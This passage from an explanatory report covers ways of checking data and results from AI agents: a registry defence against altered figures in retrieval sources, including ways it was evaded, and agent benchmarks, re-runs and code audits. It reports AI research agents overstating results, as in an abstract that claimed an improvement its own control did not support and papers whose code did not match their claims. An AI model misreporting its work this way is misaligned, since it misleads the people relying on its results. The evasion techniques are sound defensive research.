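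If one document gives the standard deduction for a single person as $15,500 and three others give $15,000, RAGShield blocks the passage with $15,500 and supplies one with $15,000 instead.

Patil tested RAGShield on 430 altered figures in text from five IRS publications. Some figures differed from the original by only $1. RAGShield caught all 430, while a check based on embeddings caught 79.

The test's design made a perfect score easier to achieve. Patil built the registry from the same publications and altered only figures that appeared in at least two passages, so there was always a correct copy to compare. The test left out 113 of the registry's 199 different items because they didn't meet that condition. The test for false alarms used 100 passages that contained no government figures, so it doesn't show how often RAGShield would reject a correct one.

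Patil also tried to evade the check, and 43 of 139 attempts succeeded. The program didn't recognise "$15.5K", amounts written out in words, or an amount given as 103.3% of the previous year's. It caught every altered figure that it extracted.

The method depends on a clean registry. In a separate test with three sources, RAGShield detected 83.3% of altered figures whether all three sources were clean or one was false, but only 45.8% when all three were false. With two false sources it detected 87.5%, but Patil notes that the system may then be flagging the correct value, because two of the three sources give the false one.

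Sources also have to be independent. Patil treats an agency's own publication and an official notice of the same figure as independent. Comparing the two can detect tampering with one of them, but not a mistake in the agency's original decision. Nobody can check a new experimental result against a registry, because it hasn't been published before.

### Telling an agent to look for problems

An agent can notice many faults by inspecting the data, if it looks for them. Chen and Arifuzzaman, in *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, tested this with 33 data-preparation tasks based on ten groups of data, including river flows, business loans and food inspections. The data contained problems such as mixed units or sources that disagreed, and every group involved either a dropped source or incomplete coverage. The benchmark scored agents separately on producing correct data and on telling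 the user about the problems.

Chen and Arifuzzaman then had Claude Haiku 4.5 follow a four-step procedure:

1. **Plan:** the model reads the task and writes down the goals, the likely input files and what the answer should cover.
2. **Run:** the agent does the work as usual, with the plan in its instructions.
3. **Verify:** a model reads the answer, and a program checks the format of the files.
4. **Resolve:** if the check fails, the agent tries again with corrections or passes the task to a person.

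With the procedure, Haiku reported an average of 90% of the problems, up from 74% and slightly more than the 85% that the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported without it. When the task gave no hint about a problem, Haiku's average rose from 57% to 74%, so it still missed about a quarter of those problems.

The average task score also rose, from 0.71 to 0.90. Chen and Arifuzzaman attribute 57% of that gain to planning, 48% to software that accepted answers in slightly the wrong format, and 6% to retries after verification. Tasks that scored lower offset 10% of it. They don't break down the share of problems reported in the same way, but planning probably mattered most there too, because the retries contributed little.

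The retries had little effect because the verifier had no new evidence about whether the data was sound. It read the answer and the result of the format check, but it didn't examine the data. Chen and Arifuzzaman suggest having the verifier run small tests on the files.

The procedure didn't help two weaker models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4o-mini. Haiku 4.5 is an old model, and newer ones may report more problems without being told to. Some faults were much harder to notice than others. Without the procedure, Haiku missed only 1 of 19 problems with units, but all 18 cases where the documentation described a different format from the one in the file.

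An agent that inspects a file can find only the faults visible in it. It could notice that a week of readings is missing, but not that the instrument names in Jeon's table are false.

### Running the work again

A re-run takes more work than reading the file, but it can expose faults that reading cannot find. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes five studies in which a research agent running GPT-6.1 Sol chose its own question, ran the experiments and wrote a paper. A second agent, running Claude Opus 5.5, then repeated the calculations from the saved records.

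The reviewer reproduced the reported numbers in every first draft. It still asked for major revision of four of the five papers and minor revision of the other, mainly because of how the results were interpreted.

In one paper, an agent tested whether satellite data helps to match wetlands with similar water conditions. In a control experiment the agent had planned, shuffled satellite data changed the result as much as the real data did. The draft's abstract still presented the improvement. After the review, the agent wrote that an improvement due to the satellite data "was not established". In another paper, the abstract led with the largest of four estimates.

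A paper on Swiss crops used one database of farmers' declarations both as the truth and as the labels for auditing, so a mistake in a declaration would have appeared on both sides of the comparison. The agent had chosen the declarations on the advice of another model, which had warned that calibrating and testing with a single map would hide the map's errors. The revised paper states that it treats the declarations as perfectly repeatable and didn't measure errors in field audits.

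Fujimura acknowledges that the reviewer ran the research agent's own code, so the re-run wasn't an independent implementation and couldn't show that the labels were correct.

In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) show how often a re-run can succeed despite a flaw. Their system, ReAgent, compares a paper's claims with the code and then runs the experiments. They tested it on 96 of 188 projects by a single automated research system. The other 92 lacked a dataset, code or something else needed for an audit.

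People checked all 96 projects to establish the right answers. The reported results could be reproduced in 33, but in eight of those the code didn't match the paper or had another flaw. A check that only ran the experiments would have passed all eight, but ReAgent found seven of them by reading the code.

In one project, a paper credited a technique with reducing an error from 0.1829 to 0.1539, but the code used a different technique. Another common flaw was leakage, where a program gets access to the test answers while it is being trained or tuned. Rerunning a program with this flaw gives the same inflated score each time.

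Reading the code also produces false alarms. ReAgent's published percentages imply that it found 23 of the 28 projects with a flaw in the code and wrongly flagged 16 of the other 68. Shen and colleagues stress that a project can match its paper perfectly even if the experiment is bad.

Running the code exposed one broken source file. A project reported an image-quality score of 32.24, but ReAgent could reach only 30.66. The file that should have held the trained model contained a web page instead. ReAgent classified the result as blocked, because a missing model doesn't show that the original score was false.

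A program's result depends on its code, its data and sometimes chance, so running it again with the same code and data repeats any mistake in them. To find the mistake, someone has to change the part that might be wrong.

| What the checker uses | What a different result can reveal |
|---|---|
| Same code, same data | A figure changed by hand, a missing step or the effect of chance |
| New code, same data | A mistake in the original program, such as a filter that drops records |
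| Same code, new data | A fault in the original data, or a result that holds only there |

New code should be based on the figure's written definition, because someone who starts from the old program may copy its mistake. If new data gives a different result, more investigation is needed, because the two datasets may really differ.

In the clinic example, a re-run would expose the fake visits only if the dataset loaded properly the second time. If loading failed again, the program would generate another 5,000 fake visits and probably report a similar accuracy.

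### Checking raw records by hand

The most expensive method is for a person to take a sample of records and compare each with whatever it describes, such as a paper form, a photograph or the instrument itself. If a share *f* of the records is wrong, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains at least one wrong record is about:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 5% of records are wrong, a random sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Finding no errors in 60 records is therefore good evidence that fewer than about 5% are wrong, but a sample of that size can easily miss rarer faults. Jeon's table of 124,432 rows included a block of 136 rows, and a random sample of 60 would have about a 6% chance of including any of that block. If a file combines data from several places, it is better to sample the data from each place separately.

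Checking the file's records against the originals can reveal invented or altered records, but not missing ones. To find those, like the 196 lost bookmark links, the person has to start from the originals and look for each one in the file.

An agent can draw the sample and set out the records for a person to compare. It should hide the file's value until the person has written down what the original shows, because people tend to see the answer they expect.

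Every method except direct inspection compares one record or calculation with another, so it can miss a mistake that both share. Two of Fujimura's papers report how well their methods agreed with a national inventory of wetlands. An agent can count the entries in that inventory, rerun the analysis and compare the totals with another database. But if the inventory lists a marsh that farmers drained years ago, someone may have to visit the site to find the error.
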